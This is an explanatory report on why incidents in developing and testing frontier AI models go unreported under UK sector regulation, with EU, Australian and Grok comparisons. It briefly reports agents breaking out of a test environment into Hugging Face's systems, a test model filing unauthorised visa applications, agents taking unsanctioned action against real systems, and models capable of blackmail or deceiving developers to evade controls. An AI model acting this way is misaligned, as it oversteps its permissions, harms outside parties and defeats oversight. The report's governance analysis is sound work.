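# Regulatory gaps for frontier AI: why incidents in developing and deploying foundation models go unreported

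## What sector regulators cover and what counts as an AI incident

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a vast amount of data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on foundation models, which European Union law calls general-purpose AI models. The few companies that train the most capable ones, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Neither the United Kingdom nor the US federal government has set up a regulator specifically for them. Both rely on sector regulators, which are public bodies whose legal powers cover one industry or one kind of harm. Examples include the regulators for medicines, finance and data protection.

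Critics think this leaves a gap, and some officials agree. In February 2024 the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a response to a public consultation, conceded that general-purpose systems did not fit neatly within any single regulator's remit, meaning the companies, activities and harms over which it has legal power. A few months later *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane's paper for the London think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), warned that the reports some regulators would collect were unlikely to capture the new kinds of harm that frontier AI might cause, and that ministers risked learning of those harms from the news. More recent criticism concerns the reporting laws themselves, which GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) argues do not reliably get incidents reported or investigated. Fischer and Presta's *AI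 Goes Off Script* (2026) says that in practice companies decide how, when and what to report.

The European Union is the main exception. Its AI Act puts developers themselves under the supervision of the AI Office, part of the European Commission. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach of July 2026, in which its agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, counts that breach as reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found four jurisdictions with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025: China, the EU, California and South Korea. New York has since passed a law too. The UK and the US federal government come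 much closer to leaving these models unregulated.

### One model, from training to a hiring decision

The UK Government's 2024 document describes a hypothetical case in which a foundation model passes through several companies. Count Your Pennies Ltd, an accountancy firm, buys an off-the-shelf recruitment tool from Quantum Talent Technologies, which built it on a foreign company's foundation model. The tool rejects Ms Smith, a clearly suitable candidate, and she files a discrimination claim. The foreign company is later found to have trained its model on biased employment records. The foreign company is the developer, and Quantum Talent Technologies is its customer because it buys access to the model directly. Count Your Pennies is a deployer, an organisation that uses a model, or a product built on one, in its own work.

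Long before Ms Smith applied, the developer had collected and cleaned its data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model then worked through billions or trillions of examples and gradually learned the patterns in them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, engineers shape the model's behaviour by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't, testing between rounds until the results satisfy them. The developer holds nearly all the important information about what went into the data, what the tests found and which bad results it decided to accept, and outside testers see what it chooses to show them.

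A test could harm people because developers now test agents, which are models equipped with tools such as a web browser, memory and control of a computer. An agent with a live internet connection can act on real websites and on other people's machines.

Developers also use some models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that these versions can differ from released ones. Developers often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let them read private code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI writes about 90% of internal code. Internal use doesn't generate the user complaints, press coverage and independent research that a product on the market does, so regulators cannot independently find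 out which systems exist or what they have done. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, also find that outside oversight is limited. They want developers to disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge.

After release, the developer sells access to the model through an app or through an interface that other companies' software can call. The developer can scan the requests and answers that pass through its servers, but it can't see the resulting hiring decision. Quantum Talent Technologies knows how it built the tool, Count Your Pennies knows whom it turned down, and Ms Smith knows that she didn't get the job. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single actor can see all the warning signs.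 Automated monitoring has limits too. The paper cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### How a regulator gets its remit

A regulator has only the powers that a statute gives it, and the statute sets out which companies, activities and harms it covers. The regulator can demand documents or require reports within those limits, but a company can decline any request that falls outside them. Wei and Heim (2025), in an earlier version of their paper, give some American examples of reporting requirements. Hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration, and makers of medical devices must report malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that trains foundation models does not fall into any of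 these categories. Reporting rules also exist for self-driving cars, but they do not generally apply to general-purpose AI.

Some regulators' remits partly cover developers. A data protection authority can question almost any company, including a frontier developer, but only about personal data. The UK Government accepts that some regulators can already enforce existing law against developers, but it worries that many of them struggle to do so and that the law commonly places liability on the last company in the chain. Ms Smith's claim would fall on Count Your Pennies, which never saw the training data and could not have retrained the model. If the same biased model were also used in hospital software, a health regulator and an equality regulator might each investigate half of the same fault, perhaps without either learning of the other's investigation.

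Part of the difficulty is that safety rules tend to start from what a product is for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that risk management normally begins by stating the intended use, and that some standards cover only one class of product, such as medical devices. But a foundation model has no single intended use until someone builds something with it.

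A country could instead put one body in charge of a technology wherever it is used. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission comes close to this for civilian nuclear power and materials, and Kwon and Casper note that it keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. In its 2023 white paper, the UK Government chose to regulate the context in which people use AI rather than particular technologies, because the risks of a foundation model vary so much with its application. For most AI that seems sensible. A chatbot that advises patients poses different dangers from one that drafts adverts, and a medical regulator will understand those dangers far better than a general AI regulator would. The approach is much less useful for a model still in training, which has no context of use yet.

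Sector regulators can examine how a product was developed if the law lets them. In Kwon and Casper's other comparison, drug companies must send the FDA their trial protocols and results before and during testing. A drug company falls within the FDA's remit from the start because it knows it is making a drug, but a foundation model enters medicine or finance only when someone turns it into a medical or financial product, after the original training and testing are over. CLTR similarly argued in its reply to the UK government that existing regulators would struggle to "reach" the relevant companies across a model's life, and that the burden could fall on smaller firms further down the chain.

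### Hazards, near misses and harm events

Safety specialists distinguish an accident from the conditions that make it possible. In Wei and Heim's scheme, a hazard is such a condition in the system. For example, experiments have shown that models are capable of blackmail and deception, and that capability is a hazard even if no model ever blackmails anyone outside a laboratory. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A harm event is one that did cause harm, such as when an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code in 2025.

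One example of a near miss appears in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that a model under test, unable to load a practice copy of a US government form, had found the real one on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. "Near miss" seems the better label because nothing came of the applications, though one could argue that sending unauthorised forms to a government is already a small harm.

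Definitions of "AI incident" differ over exactly this kind of event. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, requires actual harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an incident for the OECD as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

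- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD defines an event that could plausibly lead to such harm as a hazard, and explicitly counts near misses as hazards. Wei and Heim's working definition of an incident covers both near misses and harm events. Under both schemes, the deleted code would therefore be an incident and the capacity for blackmail a hazard, but the visa applications are an incident for Wei and Heim and only a hazard for the OECD. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition as of July 2025 and do not suggest that theirs is ideal or ready for use in law. Under the OECD's definition, harm can count even before a model is released, for example if training it on proprietary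 material infringes copyright.

The choice of definition affects which events are counted. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, used the OECD's terms. When an event from the OECD's news monitor had no entry in a curated database, the study kept it only if the report described harm that had occurred. The visa applications would probably fail that test. Many other events would too, if AI resembles medicine. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. No comparable figure exists for AI, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. But many near misses are likely to occur during developers' testing, which is a good reason to prefer the wider meaning of "incident" for frontier models.

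Laws differ on what counts as an AI incident. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" depends mainly on harm that has already happened, while California's "critical safety incident" also includes one kind of event that hasn't caused harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Cybersecurity reporting is an awkward substitute for either. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that cybersecurity reporting rules are designed for malicious attacks in which the system's operator is the victim. They fit poorly when a developer's own agent breaks into someone else's computers, because the operator is then the source of the incident.

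### Five questions about any incident

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses reporting arrangements partly by whether an official channel exists, whether the law requires reporting and whether that requirement covers near misses. These criteria apply to the reporting system as a whole. Following a particular incident outwards from the company helps show why it did or did not reach the authorities.

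1. Does any body have legal power over this company? A hospital regulator has none over a firm that only trains models, however many hospitals use the result.

2. Does that power reach this stage of the model's life? Legal duties often begin when a company "deploys" a system or places it on the market, and a model that never leaves the building may do neither. Under one bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, Kwon and Casper note, officials could enforce the rules only against systems released externally.

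3. Does the event meet the reporting trigger, meaning the conditions in the law that oblige a company to report? Small gaps here matter. Some US states once exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then stayed silent even when thieves had taken the encryption key along with the data. In states that closed the loophole, according to research that Wei and Heim cite, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

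4. Does someone who knows of it have a reason to tell? Anthropic reported the visa applications to the government itself, so a legal duty is not the only route. Left to themselves, though, people tend to complain to whoever is nearest. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority. Employees may know far more than any consumer, but fear of reprisal is one of the main reasons why individuals in other industries keep quiet.

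5. Can whoever receives the report investigate and act? An agency may have the right to receive a report and no right to inspect the model or question the staff. Even the EU's rules, as GovAI points out, do not require an independent external investigation.

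## The United Kingdom: many regulators, none responsible for foundation models

The UK's policy dates from a white paper published in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. In it, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI within their own fields. The principles were safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and have it put right. The white paper created no new regulator and gave the principles no legal force. The government said it might later require regulators to have "due regard" to them, but wanted to see how the voluntary version worked first.

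*Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, by Mulani and Whittlestone, quotes the white paper as saying that monitoring the computing power used in training "could involve statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". No such requirement followed. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a voluntary pilot in which companies would report a model's abilities and computing power before, during and after training. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) asked the government to explain how the principles would work where no specific regulator existed or several shared the job. In hiring, for example, one body deals with discrimination and another with personal data.

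By February 2024 the government had accepted much of this. According to Haynes Boone's *Publication of UK Government's Response to 2023 White Paper on AI Regulation*, ministers recognised that a single flaw in one model could cause harm across the economy, and that it was not always clear how existing rules applied to highly capable models. The government considered giving those models' developers new responsibilities but did not legislate.

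### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's argument

Shaffer Shane's paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience followed in June 2024. It starts from the premise that AI systems fail in ways nobody anticipated. If regulators can't list the failures in advance, they have to learn from them as they happen, the way authorities in aviation and medicine do. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents in deployed systems since 2014. That count is rough because it includes only failures that journalists heard about, and it leaves out failures in training and testing.

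The second premise is specific to British policy. A government that regulates AI by context needs to know how AI behaves in each context, so Shaffer Shane presents incident reporting as supporting the white paper's approach. Reports would show officials whether their rules were working and help them coordinate when they had to act quickly. They would also give the government's testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, early warning of larger harms.

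The third premise is that the government didn't have this information. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then in charge of AI policy, lacked a central, up-to-date picture of four kinds of incident:

- failures in highly capable foundation models, such as discrimination or agents that pursue the wrong goals;
- failures in the government's own use of AI, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits;
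- misuse that somebody has detected, such as a disinformation campaign or work on a biological weapon;
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, such as the case in 2023 of a Belgian man whom a chatbot encouraged to end his life.

Incidents go unreported for different reasons. Ministers could simply instruct a government department to report when it wrongly stops someone's benefits. A company that catches a user working on a weapon may have no duty to report it. Failures in the models themselves may go unreported because each regulator has a limited remit. The medicines regulator receives reports about medical devices, the financial regulator receives reports about banks, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, has powers over online services under the Online Safety Act. A company that is training or testing a model may fall under none of them.

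Shaffer Shane leaves open the possibility that regulators will hear of some incidents, and makes similarly cautious recommendations. The government should begin by reporting incidents in its own public services, perhaps by extending the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish details of the algorithms they use. It should also ask regulators and outside experts where the worst gaps are. Finally, DSIT should develop the staff and systems to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database. None of these steps would have placed a duty on developers, and the recommendation to consult regulators and experts suggests that nobody had yet mapped the gaps in detail.

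### One flaw and three regulators

A hypothetical example shows the gaps. Suppose a developer in California updates its model, and the new version occasionally drops the word "not" from summaries of long texts. Three British companies have built products on the model. In a hospital, a note-taking tool records that a patient can have penicillin when the doctor said she cannot, and she has a severe reaction. A bank's assistant tells savers they can withdraw their money early without a charge, when the terms say they cannot. A recruiter's screening software rejects a candidate after recording that she needs a visa, when her application says she does not.

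The hospital's case has the clearest reporting rule. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A tool that only transcribes speech probably isn't a device, but one that summarises a consultation for use in the patient's care probably is. If so, the device rules that took effect in June 2025 require the manufacturer to report a serious incident, normally within 15 days and sooner if someone dies. The duty also covers near misses that might have led to death or serious harm. Hospital staff can also report through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. But the manufacturer's duty falls on the company that sells the note-taking tool. That company may well trace the fault to the model, but it can then learn only what its contract with the developer entitles it to know.

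The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires the firms it authorises to report anything it would reasonably expect to be told about. A bank whose AI assistant had misled thousands of savers should certainly report that, but if the assistant had misled only a dozen, the bank might refund them without telling the FCA. Any report would probably describe the bank's own failing, which is giving customers poor information. The FCA can demand more information from the bank, but its ordinary powers to do so cover only authorised firms and people connected with them. A developer that sells a model to the bank, or to the bank's software supplier, is usually neither.

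Nobody has to report the rejected candidate's case. Under UK data protection law, an organisation must tell the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) about a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A breach here means a security failure, such as a leak or an accidental deletion. The recruiter's records are secure but inaccurate. Keeping inaccurate records may break other parts of the law, but it doesn't trigger the duty to report a breach. The ICO would hear of the case only if the candidate complained, and she would first have to guess that software had misread her application.

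The ICO is nevertheless the regulator best placed to question the developer. It can demand information from companies that process personal data, and from others when it suspects a breach of data protection law. The MHRA might also be able to seek information from a supplier when deciding what to do about a particular device. A UK regulator could therefore compel a developer to answer some questions, but only about personal data or the device, and enforcing those demands against a company in California could be slow. None of the three regulators could open a general inquiry into how the developer had tested its update or what else had gone wrong with it.

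The regulators would also struggle to see that they had the same problem. The MHRA would have a report about a note-taking tool, the FCA might have one about savings accounts, and the ICO would have at most a complaint about a job application. Unless these named the underlying model and its version, nothing in them would connect the three cases. The FCA and the ICO meet in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, together with Ofcom and the competition regulator, but the MHRA isn't a member. The developer is best placed to notice the shared problem, because three sets of customers might complain to it in the same week, but it could correct the model without telling any authority.

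### Rules that might reach the developer

The UK's strongest existing power over suppliers is in finance. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The obvious candidates are cloud computing companies. A designated company must report major incidents to the regulators and to the financial firms it serves, and the regulators can demand information from it and give it directions. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any company.

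If the Treasury designated the developer in the example, the FCA could question it directly but might still never hear about the missing "not". The duty to report covers serious disruption to a service or serious damage to financial firms' data, and a model that runs all day and is occasionally wrong has arguably caused neither. Designation also depends on how heavily the financial system relies on a company, not on what its models can do. Regulators could also try to reach the developer through banks' contracts, since financial rules require these to give regulators access to the suppliers of important outsourced work. That access may not help when a savings chatbot runs on a model two contracts removed from the bank, and neither route covers the hospital.

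The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would reach more sectors. It would update the UK's 2018 rules on the security of essential services and let authorities designate critical suppliers to those services. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* gives the government's examples of such suppliers, including companies that provide diagnostics to the NHS. If several authorities could designate the same supplier, they would have to coordinate their decisions, but the three regulators in the earlier example have no such obligation over a shared model.

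Ministers added AI to the bill late in its passage. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October 2026 that should help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the clause much more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their own models and penalise those that refuse. On this reading, a developer could be covered as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used its model. Smith also objects to the timing, which in effect left Parliament one Monday to scrutinise the clause.

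If Smith is right about its breadth, the clause is the most important change to the UK position since 2023, because it would let a British authority question a developer about the model itself. Its reach would still depend on cyber security and essential services. The bill's regime covers hospitals but not recruiters, and banks follow separate rules. The government has also widened the test for reporting cyber incidents (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*), but a summary with a missing word is not obviously a cyber incident, even in a hospital. Much will depend on the secondary legislation.

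### What the AI Security Institute can do

The officials most likely to understand such a fault work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. AISI tests frontier models, sometimes before release, under voluntary arrangements with the developers. It can publish its findings, advise ministers and warn a company privately. In October 2026 its scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models after working with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

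AISI has no statutory power to demand a model or stop a release. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that a company will act if AISI thinks a model is more dangerous than the company does.

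AISI does find out about incidents in its own tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI has recorded 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. In July 2026, AISI and two frontier developers published accounts of such behaviour. These publications are encouraging, but outsiders can learn little from the two companies' accounts about how many similar events other developers have not disclosed.

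One reasonable argument for leaving AISI without powers is that companies may be more candid with scientists who can't fine them. Mulani and Whittlestone worried in 2023 that a reporting scheme could discourage companies from running tests that might reveal risks, and that compulsory sharing might reduce the amount and quality of what companies sent. They thought officials might have to promise limits on how they would use the information, and perhaps offer protection from liability. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as being in a delicate position while calls for regulation grow. Giving the legal powers to a separate regulator and keeping AISI as its technical adviser could help protect AISI's relationships with companies, although they might well become warier of AISI anyway.

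### Emergency powers and the promised legislation

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience returned to the subject in September 2025 with *Preparing for AI security incidents*, which is mainly about what ministers could do after a serious incident. Gevao, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, quotes its conclusion that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". The Centre's report called the existing safeguards, which rely heavily on voluntary commitments, "imperfect and fragile".

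The Centre modelled its proposals on the UK's approach to biological security. The government would gather information about threats, require proportionate precautions and rehearse its response with the leading AI companies. In an acute incident, ministers would have strong legal powers to demand information from AI companies, tell them what to do and, where needed, limit who could use a model. Companies would also have to report serious incidents to the government, a stronger requirement than any of the three steps in the 2024 paper. TIME suggested the idea could spread to other countries with limited jurisdiction. That seems plausible, since a government that can't control how a company trains a model in California may still be able to restrict the model's use at home.

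The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives UK ministers general powers to make temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage and existing law is not enough. But ministers can use these powers only when an emergency has happened or is about to happen, so the powers do little to help officials notice a fault while it is still minor. Incident reporting would complement them, because a minister who can switch off a model but first hears of the problem from the news may act too late or switch off the wrong thing.

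Parts of the Centre's programme reappeared in 2026. In August, the government proposed powers to order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular supplier or to disable products they had already installed (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). The supplier might never receive a copy of the order. Such an order could remove the faulty model from the hospital without anyone questioning the developer. In September, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers including an "AI kill switch" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Howse reported that ministers were by then exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security.

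On 12 October the Cabinet Office said that ministers would consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses through the cyber bill and the wider regime around it. Officials had also begun planning for incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". A few days earlier, however, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

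The government has not yet introduced the frontier AI bill. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in vaguer terms. Gevao noted that by September 2025 the government had announced neither the scope of a bill nor a date for consulting on one. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It identified ten gaps, including the absence of mandatory incident reporting, weak controls on training and internal use, and too little protection for whistleblowers. By convention the government has two months to reply, so its response is due in January 2027. For now, a frontier developer that has a serious incident in training, testing or internal use has no general duty to tell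 any UK authority.

### The case for using existing regulators

One can support the British approach and still accept that the gap exists. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends more money for existing regulators and a clear timetable for dealing with known gaps. It argues that a bill on frontier AI would be justified only alongside those measures. Most people will encounter AI through a hospital, a bank or an employer, and a new regulator for developers would not make the MHRA or the FCA better at their own jobs.

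The strongest evidence for this view comes from finance. Schwab and colleagues examined five sets of guidance for financial firms, one of them British. None created a statutory duty, yet the researchers classed 15 of the 21 provisions as enforceable. Financial firms take even informal guidance seriously because they are already on the regulator's register and will have to deal with it again. The regulator can also act without waiting for Parliament. But this influence depends on a relationship that frontier developers mostly don't have with any regulator. Across all sectors, the researchers found only four provisions that called for evaluating the general-purpose model itself. None of the four was enforceable, and the only British one came from the competition regulator.

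Ministers also have to think about access to models. Smith argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, including for its cyber security, and cites GovAI research on the effects of regulatory friction, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. These figures are a reason for care, but not a strong argument against a reporting duty. The UK's delays happened without any frontier AI law, and a duty to report incidents afterwards seems less likely to delay a release than a requirement to get approval first.

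Jurisdiction is a harder problem. The committee acknowledged that companies in the US and China, outside the UK's legal reach, develop most of the leading models. A British reporting law would probably have to apply to them as a condition of doing business in the UK. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its headquarters are in London, though an American company owns it.

### How typical the UK is

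Most countries without a leading developer are in much the same position. The survey by Schwab and colleagues covers 20 such jurisdictions, including the EU, and leaves out the United States and China. It includes the UK because no company headquartered there has trained a frontier model above the survey's computing threshold, though this classification is somewhat debatable because Google DeepMind is based in London. The researchers recorded 27 operative provisions that impose or recommend some form of serious incident reporting, and 78 confirmed absences of such provisions. The UK had 44 provisions on general-purpose AI across the four areas they studied, but only two on incident reporting. One is a non-binding evaluation template for companies that provide models, and the other applies to a public authority.

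To judge whether a reporting duty could work, the researchers looked for four elements: a body to receive the report, a trigger, a deadline and a penalty for failing to report. Only three of the 27 provisions stated both a deadline and a consequence. Two were in EU law, and the third applied to the Brazilian courts' use of generative AI. Outside the EU, no binding rule in force required providers of general-purpose models to report serious AI incidents.

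Several countries have added AI to reporting schemes built for other purposes. Two Indian guidelines use the six-hour deadline of the national cyber-incident team. Israel uses its anti-money-laundering channel, among others, and South Korea uses its system for financial incidents. This is quick to set up, and the regulator already knows the companies involved. But these schemes usually keep their original reporting triggers, so an AI failure that involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not count, however serious it is. The recruiter's software is an example. Israel partly avoided the problem by telling financial bodies specifically to report suspicions involving generative AI or deepfakes.

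Such counts also depend on definitions. Wei and Heim listed South Korea among the places that require reporting for general-purpose AI, whereas Schwab and colleagues found that its main AI law and the accompanying decree created no channel for reporting serious incidents. A draft notice that might close part of the gap was out for consultation when Schwab and colleagues wrote.

The UK's institutions are typical too. Of the 144 public bodies in the survey, 31 were created specifically for AI, and only four of those had enforcement powers, including one in Kenya that existed only in a bill. AISI's lack of powers is therefore normal. None of the 20 jurisdictions has given a body the job of combining reports about different models and uses, so the three files in the British example would have stayed separate almost anywhere.

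Australia is perhaps the closest comparison. It had 45 provisions in the survey and, like the UK, just two on incident reporting. Fraser, of the law school at Queensland University of Technology, writes that an Australian consultation found existing laws inadequate and proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-impact settings. The government dropped the plan after the minister behind it lost the post in May 2025, and said it would rely on existing laws instead. It has since partly reversed that position. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes five consumer safety priorities from July 2026, including a legal duty on AI companies to build in safety and act on potential harms in advance.

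The Australian campaign group Good Ancestors has also asked for an AI incident reporting mechanism. In a submission to the Department of Home Affairs, it warned that a compromised model embedded in several critical sectors could cause cascading harm within hours. A commentary in Independent Australia proposes a register of near misses, run by the country's AI Safety Institute. Existing regulators would decide what counted as reportable in their own fields, and the institute would alert them when a pattern appeared across sectors. The register could start with government agencies, much as Shaffer Shane recommended for the UK. Someone might then notice that the hospital, the bank and the recruiter had all lost the same word, provided that each had reported it. The institute would still need a way to get an explanation from the developer.

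## Grok's image generator: where Ofcom's powers stopped

In January 2026, Grok tested the limits of Ofcom's powers over technology companies, which are much stronger than most regulators'. Grok is a foundation model made by xAI, one of Elon Musk's companies. People can use it in a standalone app or through its account on X, the social network Musk also controls. Users on X could ask Grok to alter a photo of a real person, and it would post the result publicly. Around the new year, many asked it to undress people, including children.

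Computer Weekly reported that the research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it four days to explain how it was protecting British users. X replied on time. On 12 January, Ofcom announced a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act. The main issues were whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content, taken appropriate steps to stop people seeing it, removed it quickly and kept children away from pornography. If X broke the law, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to block the site in the UK.

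Musk said Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that if "adversarial hacking" of its prompts got round this, the company would fix the bug immediately. By the next morning, X had announced that Grok would no longer put real people into revealing clothing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that the fix was incomplete. On 15 January, people in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear.

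Ofcom had also questioned xAI about the standalone Grok service. But in its update of 3 February 2026, Ofcom said it could not investigate that service for creating illegal images. It was still considering a narrower case about whether xAI used proper age checks to keep children away from pornography.

### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The Act applies to three kinds of service, which Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) describes as follows:

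- user-to-user services, which let people share content with each other, such as social networks;
- search services, which let people search more than one website or database;
- services that publish pornography, which must check users' ages.

The Act doesn't cover a chatbot that interacts only with its user, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. If a chatbot fails any of these conditions, the Act covers it, but not everything it produces. The duties on illegal content apply only to material that users share with each other or come across through a search. A chatbot that sometimes searches the web can therefore create an illegal image without breaching those duties, if it made that image without searching.

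Suppose a man uploads a photo of a colleague and asks Grok to undress her. If he asks on X, X's duties apply because the picture appears on a social network. If he makes the picture in the standalone app and then posts it on X, X's duties still apply, but they don't cover xAI's part in making it. If he makes it in the app and keeps it, the illegal content duties don't apply to anyone. The rules on pornography might apply, but they only require age checks, which wouldn't protect the colleague. Since 6 February 2026 it has been illegal to create such an image or ask for one, so the man himself may be committing a crime.

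The Act regulates design, but only of services. X must update its risk assessment before making a significant change, and letting Grok edit users' photos may well have been one. Ofcom can therefore examine X's decision to offer the feature. The Act puts no equivalent duty on xAI over the images it used to train Grok, its test results or its decision to release a model that would undress people. xAI trained and tested the model and decided to release it before any user had shared or searched for anything, so the duties had no content to cover.

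Ofcom already knew all of this. It had first explained how the Act applied to generative AI in an open letter in November 2024, and it published its guide to chatbots on 18 December 2025, a week before the start of AI Forensics' sample. On 10 December, Narayan, the AI minister, had told MPs that existing regulation already covered AI sector by sector and asked them to point out any gaps, according to *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps* (Hersey, 2025).

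### What other authorities could reach

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, could investigate Grok's developer directly. On 3 February the ICO (2026) opened formal investigations into X and xAI. These cover how the companies developed and deployed Grok, including whether they used personal data lawfully and had safeguards against harmful images. *X marks the spot*, a comparison of the two regulators' cases by the law firm Macfarlanes, calls the Online Safety Act the "messier picture" because Ofcom could not directly investigate the company that built the tool.

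A photo of a real person is usually personal data, so the ICO could act on it. A sexualised image of an invented child would be illegal but might not contain anyone's personal data, so the ICO might have to look for a breach in the training data instead. The ICO does have influence over developers on data protection, though. Poireault (2026) reported in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* that ten leading AI companies promised in October 2026 to improve their data protection after the ICO called for evidence.

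The European Commission opened its own investigation into X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that this law requires platforms such as X to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content. Like Ofcom, the Commission was therefore examining the platform, rather than xAI's duties as a developer under the AI Act.

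### The five questions, applied to Ofcom

| | Grok on X | Standalone Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Does Ofcom have power over the company? | Yes, because X's users share content | Not over the illegal images; possibly over age checks |
| Does that power reach this stage of the model's life? | It covers the release on X, including X's risk assessment | It does not cover xAI's training, testing or decision to release |
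| Did the event meet a reporting trigger? | There was no general duty to report incidents to Ofcom | The same |
| Did someone who knew have a reason to tell? | Yes: victims, journalists and researchers could see the images | Often only the person who requested the image knew |
| Could Ofcom investigate and act? | Yes, but slowly | Not over the illegal images |

The third row matters even for X, where Ofcom's powers were strongest. The Online Safety Act provides for platforms to report child sexual abuse material, but it doesn't generally require them to tell Ofcom when a new feature goes badly wrong. Ofcom acted on public reports, which were plentiful because Grok posted its pictures on a social network. Outsiders still know little about what X told the regulator. In response to a freedom of information request, Ofcom confirmed that X's reply of 9 January existed but would not release it.

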